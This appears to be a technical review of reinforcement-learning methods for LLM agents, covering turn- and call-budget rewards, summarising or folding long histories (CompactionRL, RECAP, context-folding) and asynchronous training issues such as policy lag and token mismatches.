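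Gate-Neg may have a lower success rate because its penalty for overspending can make giving up the better choice. Suppose an agent near its limit can either give up, which earns 0, or continue, which leads to success within budget with probability p and to overspending otherwise. Under Gate, continuing has an expected return of p, so the agent should always try. Under Gate-Neg, the expected return is p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above one half, so an agent with a 40% chance of finishing in time should give up. This suits a developer for whom overspending is as bad as success is good, but it reduces the number of successes if the system will cut the agent off at the limit anyway.

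Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also batched more calls when they had fewer turns. They made about 1.9 API calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The agent trained on task success alone made about one call per turn at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to batch calls. At 15 turns, it batched less than the untrained model, which averaged 1.45. These averages cover only episodes that stayed within budget. In one BabyAI episode with a budget of seven turns, an agent planned a route that would take at most five turns, sent seven moves in a single turn, and finished in four.

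Under call budgets, the number of calls agents made depended much more on task difficulty than on the stated budget. Batching does not reduce that number, so an agent can only leave some calls out, which may not be possible on a hard task.

The agents' training carried over to budgets outside the training set. In tests with budgets of 4 to 36 turns, agents trained with the better rewards kept their advantage over agents trained on task success alone. Without further training, they generally kept it on 417 harder AppWorld tasks that included unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark. The ASTRA test used AppWorld's Python interface and nearly the same instructions, so it is better evidence of transfer to new tasks and tools than to a new way of acting. No reward produced perfect compliance, so a developer with a strict limit still needs to enforce it.

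### Cutting off, carrying on or forcing an answer

Gate and Trunc both give an overspent rollout a reward of zero, yet Gate's mean regret was 4.2 points lower. They differ in which text the update uses. Suppose the budget is 10 turns, and one rollout in a group succeeds within it while another needs 12. Trunc ends the second rollout after turn 10, so the model never trains on what it would have done next. Gate keeps turns 11 and 12, so the rollout's negative advantage makes the actions in those turns less probable too.

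It isn't obvious why this should raise success within budget, which depends only on what the agent does before the limit. Perhaps habits such as making one call per turn appear both before and after the limit, so penalizing them after it also weakens them before it. Trunc also forces every training episode to stay within budget, so we can't tell from the training record whether the agent has learned to stop by itself. But Trunc generates less text, and with equal computing power it could have made more updates than Gate.

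Rewards that still favor success among overspent rollouts can also help the agent learn to solve the task before it learns to stay within budget. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group take 12 turns on a budget of 10, and two of them solve the task. Trunc, Gate and Gate-Neg each give all eight the same return, so every advantage is zero. Sigmoid-Gate and Dual give the successes an advantage of +0.75 and the failures −0.25, because a success still earns one point more than a failure with the same overspend. Gate did well without this signal, though, so such groups may have been uncommon at the budgets the team chose.

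Another approach is to let the agent answer with what it has when it reaches the limit. In *AdaTurn*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions about detailed images by zooming in on one region after another. An earlier agent of this kind, Mini-o3, scored 48.0% on the hard part of the VisualProbe benchmark with 32 turns but 26.5% with four, because it often asked for another view when it had no turns left and never answered.

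Before AdaTurn, DeepEyes treated over-budget rollouts as wrong, which discourages long searches. Mini-o3 left them out of the update, so the model learned nothing from them about what to do at the limit. In AdaTurn, if the model requests a tool on its last turn, the program deletes the request and returns to the last valid point in the episode. The program then adds a message that the budget is exhausted and that the model must give its best answer, and scores that answer. The update covers the whole rollout, including the turns before the forced answer.

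In training, the prompt stated a budget that varied between 4 and 12 turns. With four turns, the 7-billion-parameter AdaTurn agent scored 39.0% on the hard questions and 47.6% on the medium ones, compared with 26.5% and 36.7% for Mini-o3. With 32 turns, the two agents scored nearly the same. Learning to answer under tight limits therefore did not stop the agent from using a budget far larger than any in its training.

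The comparison may overstate what the training contributed. AdaTurn also forces an answer during tests, while the Mini-o3 agent could end without one. Requiring a final answer from Mini-o3 might close some of the gap. WebGPT used a similar rule for forcing answers in 2021. The ablations do show that the form of training matters, since the agent did worse when the update covered only the forced answer or left out the turns before it. Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent has to learn the final decision together with the search that leads to it.

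Forcing an agent to answer works only if partial evidence supports a useful guess. An agent that has looked at half of an image can still name the most likely object, but if it has deleted only 12 of the 20 files it was told to delete, it cannot finish the task by answering. A penalty for exceeding the budget is therefore the more natural choice for AppWorld tasks.

### Paying the agent for unused searches

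None of the five rewards in the table gives an agent extra credit for staying well below its limit. A developer who pays for every search may want such a reward, but it could lead the agent to answer before it knows enough.

Sun and colleagues pay for thrift only when the answer is correct. For a correct rollout, the efficiency reward is

(B − n)/B × (1 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min))

where B is the budget, n is the number of searches used, and n_min and n_max are the fewest and most searches among the correct rollouts in the same group. (A small constant in the last denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose the budget is five and the correct rollouts used one, two and four searches. They earn 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0 = 0. An incorrect rollout earns no efficiency reward however few searches it made.

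The training program then multiplies this reward by a weight proportional to the group's accuracy. As a result, the advantage depends mostly on how few resources the model uses when it usually gets the question right, and mostly on accuracy when it usually gets the question wrong.

Rewarding unspent budget only when the answer is correct reduces the incentive to stop early but does not remove it. Suppose an agent has used one of five searches and would be right 60% of the time if it answered now, or 62% after another search. Let w be the weight on the unspent share of the budget. Without the comparison with other rollouts, the expected reward is 0.60 × (1 + 0.8w) for answering now and 0.62 × (1 + 0.6w) for searching again, so stopping is better once w exceeds about 0.19. If the extra search would raise the chance to 70%, w would have to exceed 1.67 for stopping to be better. The reward therefore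 makes the agent search again only when the search would help enough, which is what a developer who pays for searches would want if w reflects their real price.

Training has two phases. In the first 100 updates, the budget falls from five searches to one, and the prompt at every turn includes the remaining budget and instructions to consider whether another search is worthwhile. In the second phase, the prompt includes only the total budget, given at the start. The program draws budgets of one to five searches at random, with higher probabilities for those at which accuracy lags and a minimum of 12% for each. The falling budget in the first phase is the opposite of the rising turn limits that helped web agents. Long episodes harmed those agents because they allowed aimless exploration, but five searches leave little room for it.

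With a budget of five searches, a 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 40.3% for the best rival method and 39.7% for Search-R1. On the Bamboogle set, the model also continued to improve with budgets of six to eight searches, which it had never trained with. Its score there rose from about 40% to 42%, a gain of only two or three questions out of 125.

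Restoring the budget messages after training did not help. This makes sense because the agent can work out its remaining budget from the total and the past searches, which are all in its context. An agent trained with the messages but tested without them did worse, especially at small budgets.

To check whether the efficiency reward led to premature answers, the researchers trained a second 4-billion-parameter agent without it and compared the two on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. The agent trained with the reward got 77 questions wrong that the other answered correctly. In 41 of these, or 0.33% of the test set, it had stopped with searches left. It also got 417 questions right that the other missed, for a net gain of 2.70 percentage points in accuracy.

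This is good evidence that the reward did no overall harm on these questions. The count of 41 does not fully measure early stopping, because it leaves out questions that both agents got wrong but might have solved with more searching. A limit of five searches also restricts how much an agent can lose by stopping early.

### A price that depends on the task

A fixed charge per call weighs more heavily on hard tasks, which need more calls. Ye and colleagues therefore scale the cost by an estimate of what each task requires. Before training, a separate model takes a known successful trajectory for the task, removes the unnecessary steps, and counts those that remain. That count is the task's reference budget. The separate model also lists the pieces of evidence that the remaining steps must find. The reward is

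[c + (1 − c) × b × E] × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

u = calls / reference budget + (1 − E)

- c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- E is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found.
- b, at most 0.30, sets the partial credit for a failed attempt.
- u is the cost. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two calls.
- γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises.

The tanh function keeps the second bracket between 0.5 and 1.5. A failure receives at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.5, so a wrong answer always scores lower than a right one, however much of the budget it saves.

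The term 1 − E discourages the agent from stopping early. Suppose the reference budget is four calls and an agent has found half of the evidence in two. Its cost is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If it makes two more calls and finds the rest, its cost is 1 + 0 = 1. Stopping after two calls does not lower its cost, so even a small improvement in its chance of being right makes the extra calls worthwhile. A correct answer from memory, with no calls, also has a cost of 1.

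The prompt can contain a tag for low or high effort, which sets γ during training to 1.5 for low effort and 0.67 for high effort. With a reference budget of four calls, a correct answer that finds all the evidence in six calls earns 0.68 at low effort and 0.84 at high effort. Unlike the budgets of Lamb and colleagues, the tag changes the penalty for extra calls rather than setting a limit, so a user can't request exactly ten calls.

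On GAIA's 165 questions, the average results over three test runs were:

| Model | Untrained | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% with 8.3 calls | 31.9% with 5.0 calls | 31.9% with 7.6 calls |
| 9B | 40.2% with 8.3 calls | 39.8% with 3.4 calls | 43.8% with 4.4 calls |
| 27B | 51.3% with 10.7 calls | 57.4% with 5.2 calls | 54.7% with 6.1 calls |

More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's saving at low effort came from episodes that had previously run to the cap of 20 calls. Almost all of those episodes had ended in a wrong answer, so much of the training's benefit came from ending hopeless repetition. But a judge model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

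Making fewer calls hurt accuracy more on simpler questions. On 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75.8% before training to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. It also lost accuracy on three other sets of questions that require combining facts. The 27-billion-parameter model showed no significant loss on any of the four. The training tasks all had known solutions of 7 to 12 calls, at least half of which could be removed, whereas most of these test questions need only two facts. The smaller model seems to have learned to cut calls even when few were unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained on questions closer to those in their tests, which may be why their agent gained accuracy on the same benchmark.

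An agent can also stop calling tools altogether. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which compares each rollout with the shortest correct one in its group. This standard gets stricter as the agent makes fewer calls, and after 300 updates the model made only 0.01 calls per rollout. Their own method keeps the reference budget fixed and adds a known successful trajectory to every group, so the update has a success to reinforce even when all eight of the model's own attempts fail. With this method, the same model settled at about three calls per rollout, even over 1,000 updates.

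The efficiency reward of Sun and colleagues also compares rollouts with the shortest correct one in the group. They do not report such a collapse, but their models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and OTC-PO did not collapse at 4 or 9 billion either. The comparison at 27 billion changes several things at once, so it is unclear which of them prevented the collapse. When Ye and colleagues removed the evidence term from the cost for the 9-billion-parameter model, success at low effort barely changed (39.6% compared with 39.8%) and calls rose from 3.4 to 4.0. At that size, the evidence term, which is meant to prevent early stopping, mainly shortened attempts that were going to fail.

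## Experiments on what the agent keeps of its history

A long episode can fill the context window before the agent finishes its task. Shortening the history can prevent this, but the harm to performance depends on what is left out.

| Method | What stays in the context | What the next decision can no longer depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The whole history | Nothing, until the window is full and the episode has to stop |
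| Drop old reasoning | Actions and observations | Plans, conclusions and rejected ideas that never made it into an action |
| Drop old observations | Reasoning and actions | Details the agent did not copy, such as the exact text of an error |
| Summarise | A summary, often with the last few turns | Whatever the summary omits or gets wrong |
| Close off a finished subtask | The main line of work and a short report on each subtask | The steps taken inside the subtask |

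In the perfume episode, the agent could have lost much of its history without harm. Each query repeated a fact from the previous passage ("Britney Spears birthplace", then "McComb, Mississippi location"), so the actions alone were a fair record of its progress. However, a programming agent that has ruled out three possible causes of a bug may have recorded this only in its reasoning. If the program running the agent deletes that reasoning, the agent may investigate all three again.

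### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

The Chinese company MiniMax tested this choice on its M2 models, which have 230 billion parameters. In the ablation that *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes, the program stripped the reasoning of earlier turns from the context before each new output. Keeping the reasoning gave consistent gains on agent benchmarks, and the paper describes those in deep search and software engineering as particularly large. MiniMax (2025) had already published scores for the same kind of comparison with the original M2:

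| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software projects) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with a simulated user) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |

The gain in software engineering is the smallest of the four here, so the paper may be describing later runs. A small gain would make sense because much of a programmer's progress is saved in the files.

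The comparison probably overstates the value of the information in old reasoning. M2 learned from trajectories that kept its earlier reasoning in the context, so removing that reasoning both took away information and left the model with an unfamiliar kind of context. Training a second model on contexts without the earlier reasoning would separate the two effects.

Keeping reasoning in the history also helped in smaller tests. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that it improved Qwen3 models by about 2% to 5% on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark. In *DeepTool* (2026), it helped on all seven benchmarks.

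Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, got a conflicting result when they ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 long programming, office, security and web tasks from WorkBuddyBench. Deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut token use by 63%. Most of the improvement came from the 20 security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points, while programming scores hardly changed.

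Forgetting probably didn't cause this. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score by 20 points, even though it left nearly all of the information in place. The original agent may have done unusually badly on those tasks, or any disturbance to its reasoning may have broken a pattern that was lowering its score. The paper's own method, which deletes the most predictable 80% of the paragraphs in each turn's reasoning, raised the average on all 260 tasks only from 69.9 to 71.8. It raised the security score by 22.9 points but lowered the scores in the other three categories.

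Wang and colleagues ran more informative tests, in which they froze a situation and changed only what the agent could read. In one, the agent scored 0.872 with its full history and the same with only its latest reasoning. It scored 0.760 without the latest reasoning and 0.675 with none of its reasoning. In another, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing its reasoning made no difference. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent ran another command and got the same error again.

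The experiments indicate that old reasoning matters while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion, and can be replaced once that content appears in a file, a command or a tool's output. Across recorded episodes, the agent later reworked or replanned something in 67.3% of the cases where a conclusion existed only in its reasoning, compared with 36.2% where it also existed elsewhere. Comparing moments within the same task reduced this gap from 31 points to 20, so differences between tasks explain part of it.

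This explanation fits MiniMax's scores fairly well, but not every result. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested open-ended conversations, where there are no files to hold a plan. Keeping earlier reasoning still lowered the average score on three of four tasks, including one in which the model tries to persuade people to donate. This suggests that old reasoning can sometimes mislead the model.

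### Shortening the history without training

Keeping less of the history can increase token use. Wang and colleagues also compared ways to shorten the history on 40 WorkBuddyBench tasks. The agent scored 67.5 with its full history. With a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent steps, it scored 56.4 at a window size of 5, 62.1 at 10 and 68.7 at 20. The shortest window raised total token use by 56%, presumably because the agent kept redoing work it could no longer see.

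Summarizing the history at regular intervals scored 60.5 or 70.2, depending on the interval. Ten methods that compress or manage the context in more elaborate ways all scored 1.6 to 23.3 points below the full history. With 40 tasks, each difference is weak evidence by itself, but the consistent direction suggests that shortening the history usually hurts an agent that was not trained that way.

### Learning to summarise from the final reward

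Miao Lu and colleagues introduced SUPO in October 2025 to train an agent to act and to summarize its history at the same time. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary, and the episode continues from there. *ContextPilot* (2026) reproduced SUPO as a baseline and triggered a summary at 28,500 tokens, with a maximum input of 30,000. In ReSum, an earlier system, a separate model writes the summary (*ACM*, 2026).

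SUPO trains with GRPO and gives every part of a rollout, including the summaries, the same advantage. A summary that leads to success therefore becomes more likely, but so does a bad summary in an episode that succeeded anyway.

*ECHO* (2026) describes how SUPO folds distant turns into one summary and keeps rewriting it, so a detail from the first turn is lost if any later rewrite omits it. ECHO instead rebuilds the context from separate notes on selected past turns. An omission then affects only one turn's note, but the agent has to choose which notes to retrieve.

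### Closing off a finished subtask

A full context window can interrupt an agent partway through a task. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent decide when to shorten its history, using two extra commands. "Branch" opens a subtask with written instructions, and "return" ends it with a message. The program then removes every step between the two and leaves only the message in the main thread. An agent looking for a research publication can read dozens of pages in a branch and bring back one candidate. The main thread keeps its own reasoning word for word, but the agent can no longer check why it rejected the other candidates unless the message includes the reasons.

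Training with only the final reward made the agent worse at this. On BrowseComp-Plus, the main thread grew from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000, and the share of episodes that finished within the limit fell from 81% to 74%. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties to the reward:

- −1 for main-thread tokens once that thread fills more than half of the window, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for all tokens in a branch that strayed outside its instructions, as judged by a small language model
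- −1 for a turn with a failed tool call

The program adds the penalty to the final reward, limits the sum to between 0 and 1, and then computes the advantage as in GRPO. If half of a group succeeds, an ordinary token in a successful rollout gets +1, a token in a branch that strayed gets +0.6, and a token in an overfull main thread gets −1. The penalties affect training only in successful rollouts, because the sum in a failed rollout is already at its minimum of 0.

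They trained a 36-billion-parameter model with each type of context. The summarising and folding agents could read 32,000 tokens at once and about 327,000 over an episode:

| Agent after training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, 32,000-token window | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Keeps everything, 327,000-token window | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarises when the window is full | 52.7% | 55.0% |
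| Folds, final reward only | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folds, with the penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 8,000 tokens, and the agent finished 94% of BrowseComp-Plus episodes. The summarising agent trained without such penalties, so it is fairer to compare the two methods when both use only the final reward. In that comparison, folding beat summarising by four points on BrowseComp-Plus (six of its 150 questions) and by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. These results are modest evidence that the agent should choose when to shorten its history, and better evidence that a process reward helps it learn how.

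### CompactionRL

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also has the agent summarize its history when its context window fills up, and gives a more detailed account of how to assign credit to those summaries. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.AI developed the method, and Z.AI has used it to train its 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.2.

Compaction begins when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context budget remain. With a budget of 80,000, this happens at about 70,000 tokens. The program then:

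1. adds an instruction to summarise the history, with headings such as files changed, errors met and pending tasks;
2. has the model write the summary;
3. starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary in a fixed template, and the last two turns word for word.

An episode can include up to three compactions, so the agent can work through about four times its context budget. The instruction for writing each summary includes the user's original request, but the new context does not include it separately. The summary therefore has to restate the request, and misstating it changes the task.

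The summary is an action in the same sense as a thought in ReAct, since it affects the result only through later decisions. It has more influence than an ordinary thought because it replaces the text the agent could have used to correct mistakes in it. Li and colleagues give the summary the same final reward as the rest of the rollout instead of scoring it separately, since a hand-written measure of quality may not reflect which details the agent will need.

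One experiment tested how much the summary matters by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. On a random sample of 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, scores ranged from 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B to 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 50.5% with its own summaries. The agent compacted its history only about once per task, so changing roughly one summary per task changed the score by up to 6.5 points, or 13 tasks.

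### Credit across a compaction

Compaction cuts a rollout into segments of work and summary, each with its own context. CompactionRL trains on these segments with PPO, using one rollout per task. GRPO would have to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, and compaction makes rollout durations more uneven. The model would keep changing during the wait, so the finished rollouts would come from an increasingly outdated version.

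The loss is an average over all tokens in the batch. If each segment counted equally instead, a short summary would weigh as much as a long stretch of work, and a rollout with three compactions would weigh more than one with none. Without this token-level average, the trained 106-billion-parameter model scored 60.0%, about the same as before training.

The segments also distort generalised advantage estimation, which gives the final reward less direct weight the further away it is. The program processes each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of each. Work from the start of an episode then appears to have led straight to success. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying the advantage:

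corrected advantage = (γλ)ᴺ × advantage within the segment

N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments. Suppose γλ is 0.999 and every segment has an advantage of +0.50 on its own:

| Segment | Trained tokens | Later trained tokens (N) | Multiplier | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch of work | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| Summary | 200 | 800 | 0.45 | +0.22 |
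| Second stretch of work | 800 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 |

The experiments set γ to 1 and moved λ closer to 1 for longer responses. With these settings, if the text after a response were as long as the response, the advantage would be multiplied by about 0.51.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is approximate. It gives the final reward the right distance but shrinks everything else in the segment. If finding the faulty file in the first segment raises the critic's prediction of success by 0.4, for example, the correction reduces the credit for this to 0.15. The exact calculation would have to pass values back from later segments to earlier ones, which would prevent processing segments in parallel. The approximate correction still seems worthwhile, since leaving it out lowered the larger model's score from 66.4% to 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 26.2% to 22.5% on Terminal-Bench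 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

### How much the training gained

With compaction switched on in every test, the scores were:

| Training | 30B, SWE-bench | 30B, Terminal-Bench | 106B, SWE-bench | 106B, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| PPO without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| CompactionRL, summaries left out of the update | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
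| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The larger model is GLM-4.5-Air, which the team had first trained to imitate trajectories from the stronger GLM-4.7. CompactionRL raised its score by 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ordinary PPO accounts for some of that gain, and training with compaction accounts for about 3.9 and 2.6 points of it, respectively. PPO without compaction made the smaller model slightly worse at working from summaries than it was before training.

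Training the models to write the summaries added less than two points for either model on SWE-bench Verified, which is three to four tasks in the sample. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it added 7.8 points for one model and 4.5 for the other. Learning to continue from a summary and learning to write one therefore both seem to matter, by amounts that vary with the task. The team repeated the training with two random seeds and reports similar performance.

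The summaries grew longer and more detailed when they were trained on the final reward, and shorter when they were not. A language model graded them from 0 to 5, and the average was 3.52 after training with CompactionRL and 3.30 after PPO without compaction. In one case, the agent trained without compaction recorded an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later run had passed, and it spent the rest of the episode on a problem that no longer existed.

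CompactionRL also beat the team's version of SUPO by 4.6 and 4.9 points. The two methods differ in the critic, the weighting of tokens and the treatment of segments, so this result supports the combination but doesn't show how much each part contributed. The gains depend on using compaction. When the trained model could read 160,000 tokens without compaction, its SWE-bench Verified score fell from 66.4% to 61.8%.

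### Rewarding a summary for leaving behaviour unchanged

Dozens of later actions also affect the final reward, so it is a noisy measure of a summary's quality. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, November 2026) adds a signal that depends more directly on each summary. Its premise is that a good summary should leave the agent acting as it would have with the full history.

After a compaction, the agent continues from the task prompt, the summary and the last turn. The training program then takes the text that the agent wrote and calculates how probable each token would have been if the model had still seen the original history. This needs no new rollouts. The comparison gives two signals:

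- The summary's reward is the negative of the average log-ratio between the token probabilities with the summary and with the full history. It is highest when the two agree. The program subtracts the average for other attempts at the same task.
- Each later action token gets an advantage of log(probability with the full history / probability with the summary). The model with the full history acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

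Suppose each action is one token, and the agent opens a configuration file and then reruns the tests. Given the summary, the probability was 0.2 for opening the file and 0.5 for rerunning the tests. Given the full history, these probabilities would have been 0.6 and 0.05, the second being low because the history shows that the tests have just run. Opening the file scores +1.10 and rerunning the tests scores −2.30. The summary's reward is the average, −0.60, before the comparison with other attempts. A summary that mentioned the test results would probably have received a higher reward.

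The program multiplies both signals by a small weight and adds them to GRPO's advantage for the final result. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a 32,000-token window:

| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Final reward | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Final reward and summary reward | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Final reward and teaching of later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
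| All three (RECAP) | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Final reward, 128,000-token window, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than training with the final reward alone, and it used fewer tool calls. The BrowseComp-Plus gain amounts to seven of 150 questions, and repeated tests of the same trained model varied by almost as much. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which used all 500 tasks, varied less between tests but depended strongly on the weight given to the new signals. Of the four weights tried, the two at the extremes gave 51.1% and 49.8%, while the two in between gave 46.3% and 46.5%, slightly below training with the final reward alone. There is no obvious reason for the middle weights to do worse, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gain.

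The direct reward for summaries did little by itself. On BrowseComp-Plus, it lengthened the summaries from 1,146 to 1,788 tokens and lowered accuracy. Copying more of the history is an easy way to keep behaviour the same. Teaching the later actions shortened the summaries to 468 tokens, and using both methods produced summaries of 709 tokens.

Another limitation is that the signal compares behaviour only up to the next compaction. At the second compaction, the "full" history already contains the first summary in place of the original text. If that summary leaves out a detail that the agent needs only after the second compaction, neither comparison detects the loss, though the final reward can still reflect it weakly.

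### When the original behaviour was poor

Matching the full-history agent is a sensible aim only if that agent was doing well. Suppose an agent has run the same failing command five times. With the full history, the model might run it again with probability 0.8 and try a different approach with probability 0.05. If a good summary includes the fact that the command doesn't work, the probability of the different approach rises to 0.5. RECAP then gives that approach an advantage of −2.30 and penalizes the summary that prompted it, so a summary that left the agent just as stuck would get a better reward.

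The final reward can outweigh this when some attempts in the group succeed, especially since the published code divides each action token's signal by the length of the text after the compaction. When every attempt fails, GRPO's advantage is zero, and the only remaining signals train the agent to act as it would have with the full history. These are also the cases where having the full history is least likely to lead to good actions. The teacher is the current model, though, so its signal should improve during training.

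The two sets of experiments differ on how much the full history helps the agent. In the RECAP tests, the untrained model scored 8.5 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with a long window than with compaction, so it could benefit from imitating its own behaviour with the full history. GLM-4.5-Air did about equally well either way before training, and better with summaries after CompactionRL. For that model, RECAP's extra training signal could pull the agent back towards weaker behaviour.

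Jiang and colleagues did not separate episodes that were going well from those that were going badly. One could separate them by running several continuations from the same point, with and without the compaction, and then apply the signal only where the full history led to more successes. This would require the extra rollouts that RECAP avoids.

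## Developers' reports on training large agents

Most of the experiments so far involved models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. Several developers of much larger models publish reports on how they train agents. These reports are good evidence of which problems arise at that size, but weaker evidence that any one solution works, because developers seldom repeat a large training run with a single setting changed.

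### Why long rollouts leave processors idle

In synchronous training, the model generates a batch of rollouts, and the update starts only when the last one ends. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that agent rollouts take anywhere from seconds to hours, so the wait can be long. Suppose eight processors run one rollout each, and seven finish in 10 minutes while the eighth takes an hour. The seven stand idle for 50 minutes each, which wastes 73% of the group's processor time.

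Generating rollouts takes a lot of computing time even without the waiting. In an experiment in *PEARL* (2026) with an 8-billion-parameter model and software tasks, generation took 81.8% of the running time, although it used four times as many processors as the updates.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.AI (Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University trained a 744-billion-parameter model asynchronously. One set of processors generates rollouts without stopping. When enough rollouts have finished, they go as a batch to a second set of processors, which updates the model. After a fixed number of updates, the second set sends the new parameters to the first. The system can run more than 1,000 rollouts at once.

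The drawback is policy lag, the gap between the version of the model that generated a rollout and the version that trains on it. If new parameters arrive every 10 minutes, an hour-long rollout contains text from six versions of the model, and its first turns are at least five versions old when it ends. *Li²SAO* (2026) loads new parameters between an agent's steps and limits each coding rollout to 300 turns and one hour, so an agent that used all 300 turns would have an average of 12 seconds for each.

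Moonshot AI trained its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 with a system that pauses generation once a set fraction of the rollouts has finished and resumes the rest after the update, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter's account of the company's technical report. Each agent works in its own simulated computer, which the system can save in 133 milliseconds and restore in 49.

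Asynchronous training can also change the mix of tasks in each batch. If the trainer takes rollouts as they finish, early batches contain mostly short, easy tasks and the hard ones come later. MiniMax found that this made training unstable. Its scheduler therefore keeps rollouts in the order they started, and the trainer takes finished ones only from a window at the front, for example the first 30 in a queue of 100. The window moves forward as the trainer uses up the oldest rollouts, so slow rollouts still get used, though they can delay training.

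### Training on the tokens the model actually wrote

An agent program usually handles text, while a training update needs tokens. Decoding the model's tokens into text to run the episode, then tokenizing that text again for training, can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated.

Suppose the vocabulary contains the tokens "search", "ing" and "searching". The model writes "search" with probability 0.3 and then "ing" with probability 0.5. The agent program receives the text "searching", and the trainer converts it back into the single token "searching", which had a probability of only 0.02 under the model. The update then trains a token that the model never wrote. If the trainer matches tokens by position, it also compares 0.02 with the recorded 0.3, as though the model had changed greatly since the rollout. Every later token is now one position earlier, so advantages may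 be applied to the wrong tokens, and the mask may fail to exclude part of an observation from training.

GLM-5's system avoids training on the wrong tokens by recording token identifiers, the numbers that stand for tokens, as the model produces them. A gateway between the agent program and the model keeps this record, and the trainer uses it. *GLM-5* calls this critical for asynchronous training. It gives no scores with and without the method, but the reasoning is convincing because training on the wrong tokens is a bug.

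### Limiting the effect of older versions

The gateway's record also helps with policy lag. For every token, the trainer divides the probability under the current model by the probability recorded when the model wrote it. The update multiplies the token's advantage by a weight based on this ratio, r:

weight = r if 1 − εₗ < r < 1 + εₕ, and 0 otherwise

A token whose probability has changed too much in either direction therefore has no effect on the update. PPO's clipping is less strict because it only stops an update from pushing a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. MiniMax caps high probability ratios and leaves low ones unchanged.

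The table shows how strongly each rule raises or lowers a token's probability, with limits of 0.2 and 4. Within those limits, all three rules give the same result.

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO | GLM-5 (mask) | MiniMax-M2 (cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The second row shows why PPO can become unstable when the lag is large. If a token in a failed rollout has become 50 times more probable since the model wrote it, PPO lowers its probability with a weight of 50. GLM-5's rule ignores the token, while under MiniMax's rule the model still learns something from it. Neither company's report compares the two rules.

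No rule of this kind corrects for differences in context. The current model might never have reached the situation in which the old version wrote the token. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios of all the earlier tokens, but if 2,000 tokens had each become 1% more probable, the product would exceed 400 million. *GLM-5* leaves the remaining bias uncorrected and discards any rollout whose oldest part is too many versions behind. This presumably removes the longest rollouts most often, which is a drawback because the method is meant to teach long tasks.

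GLM-5's trainer also discards rollouts that failed because the simulated computer crashed, since training on them would penalize good actions. If more than half of a group's rollouts are still valid, the trainer replaces the discarded ones with copies of valid rollouts. Otherwise, it drops the whole group.

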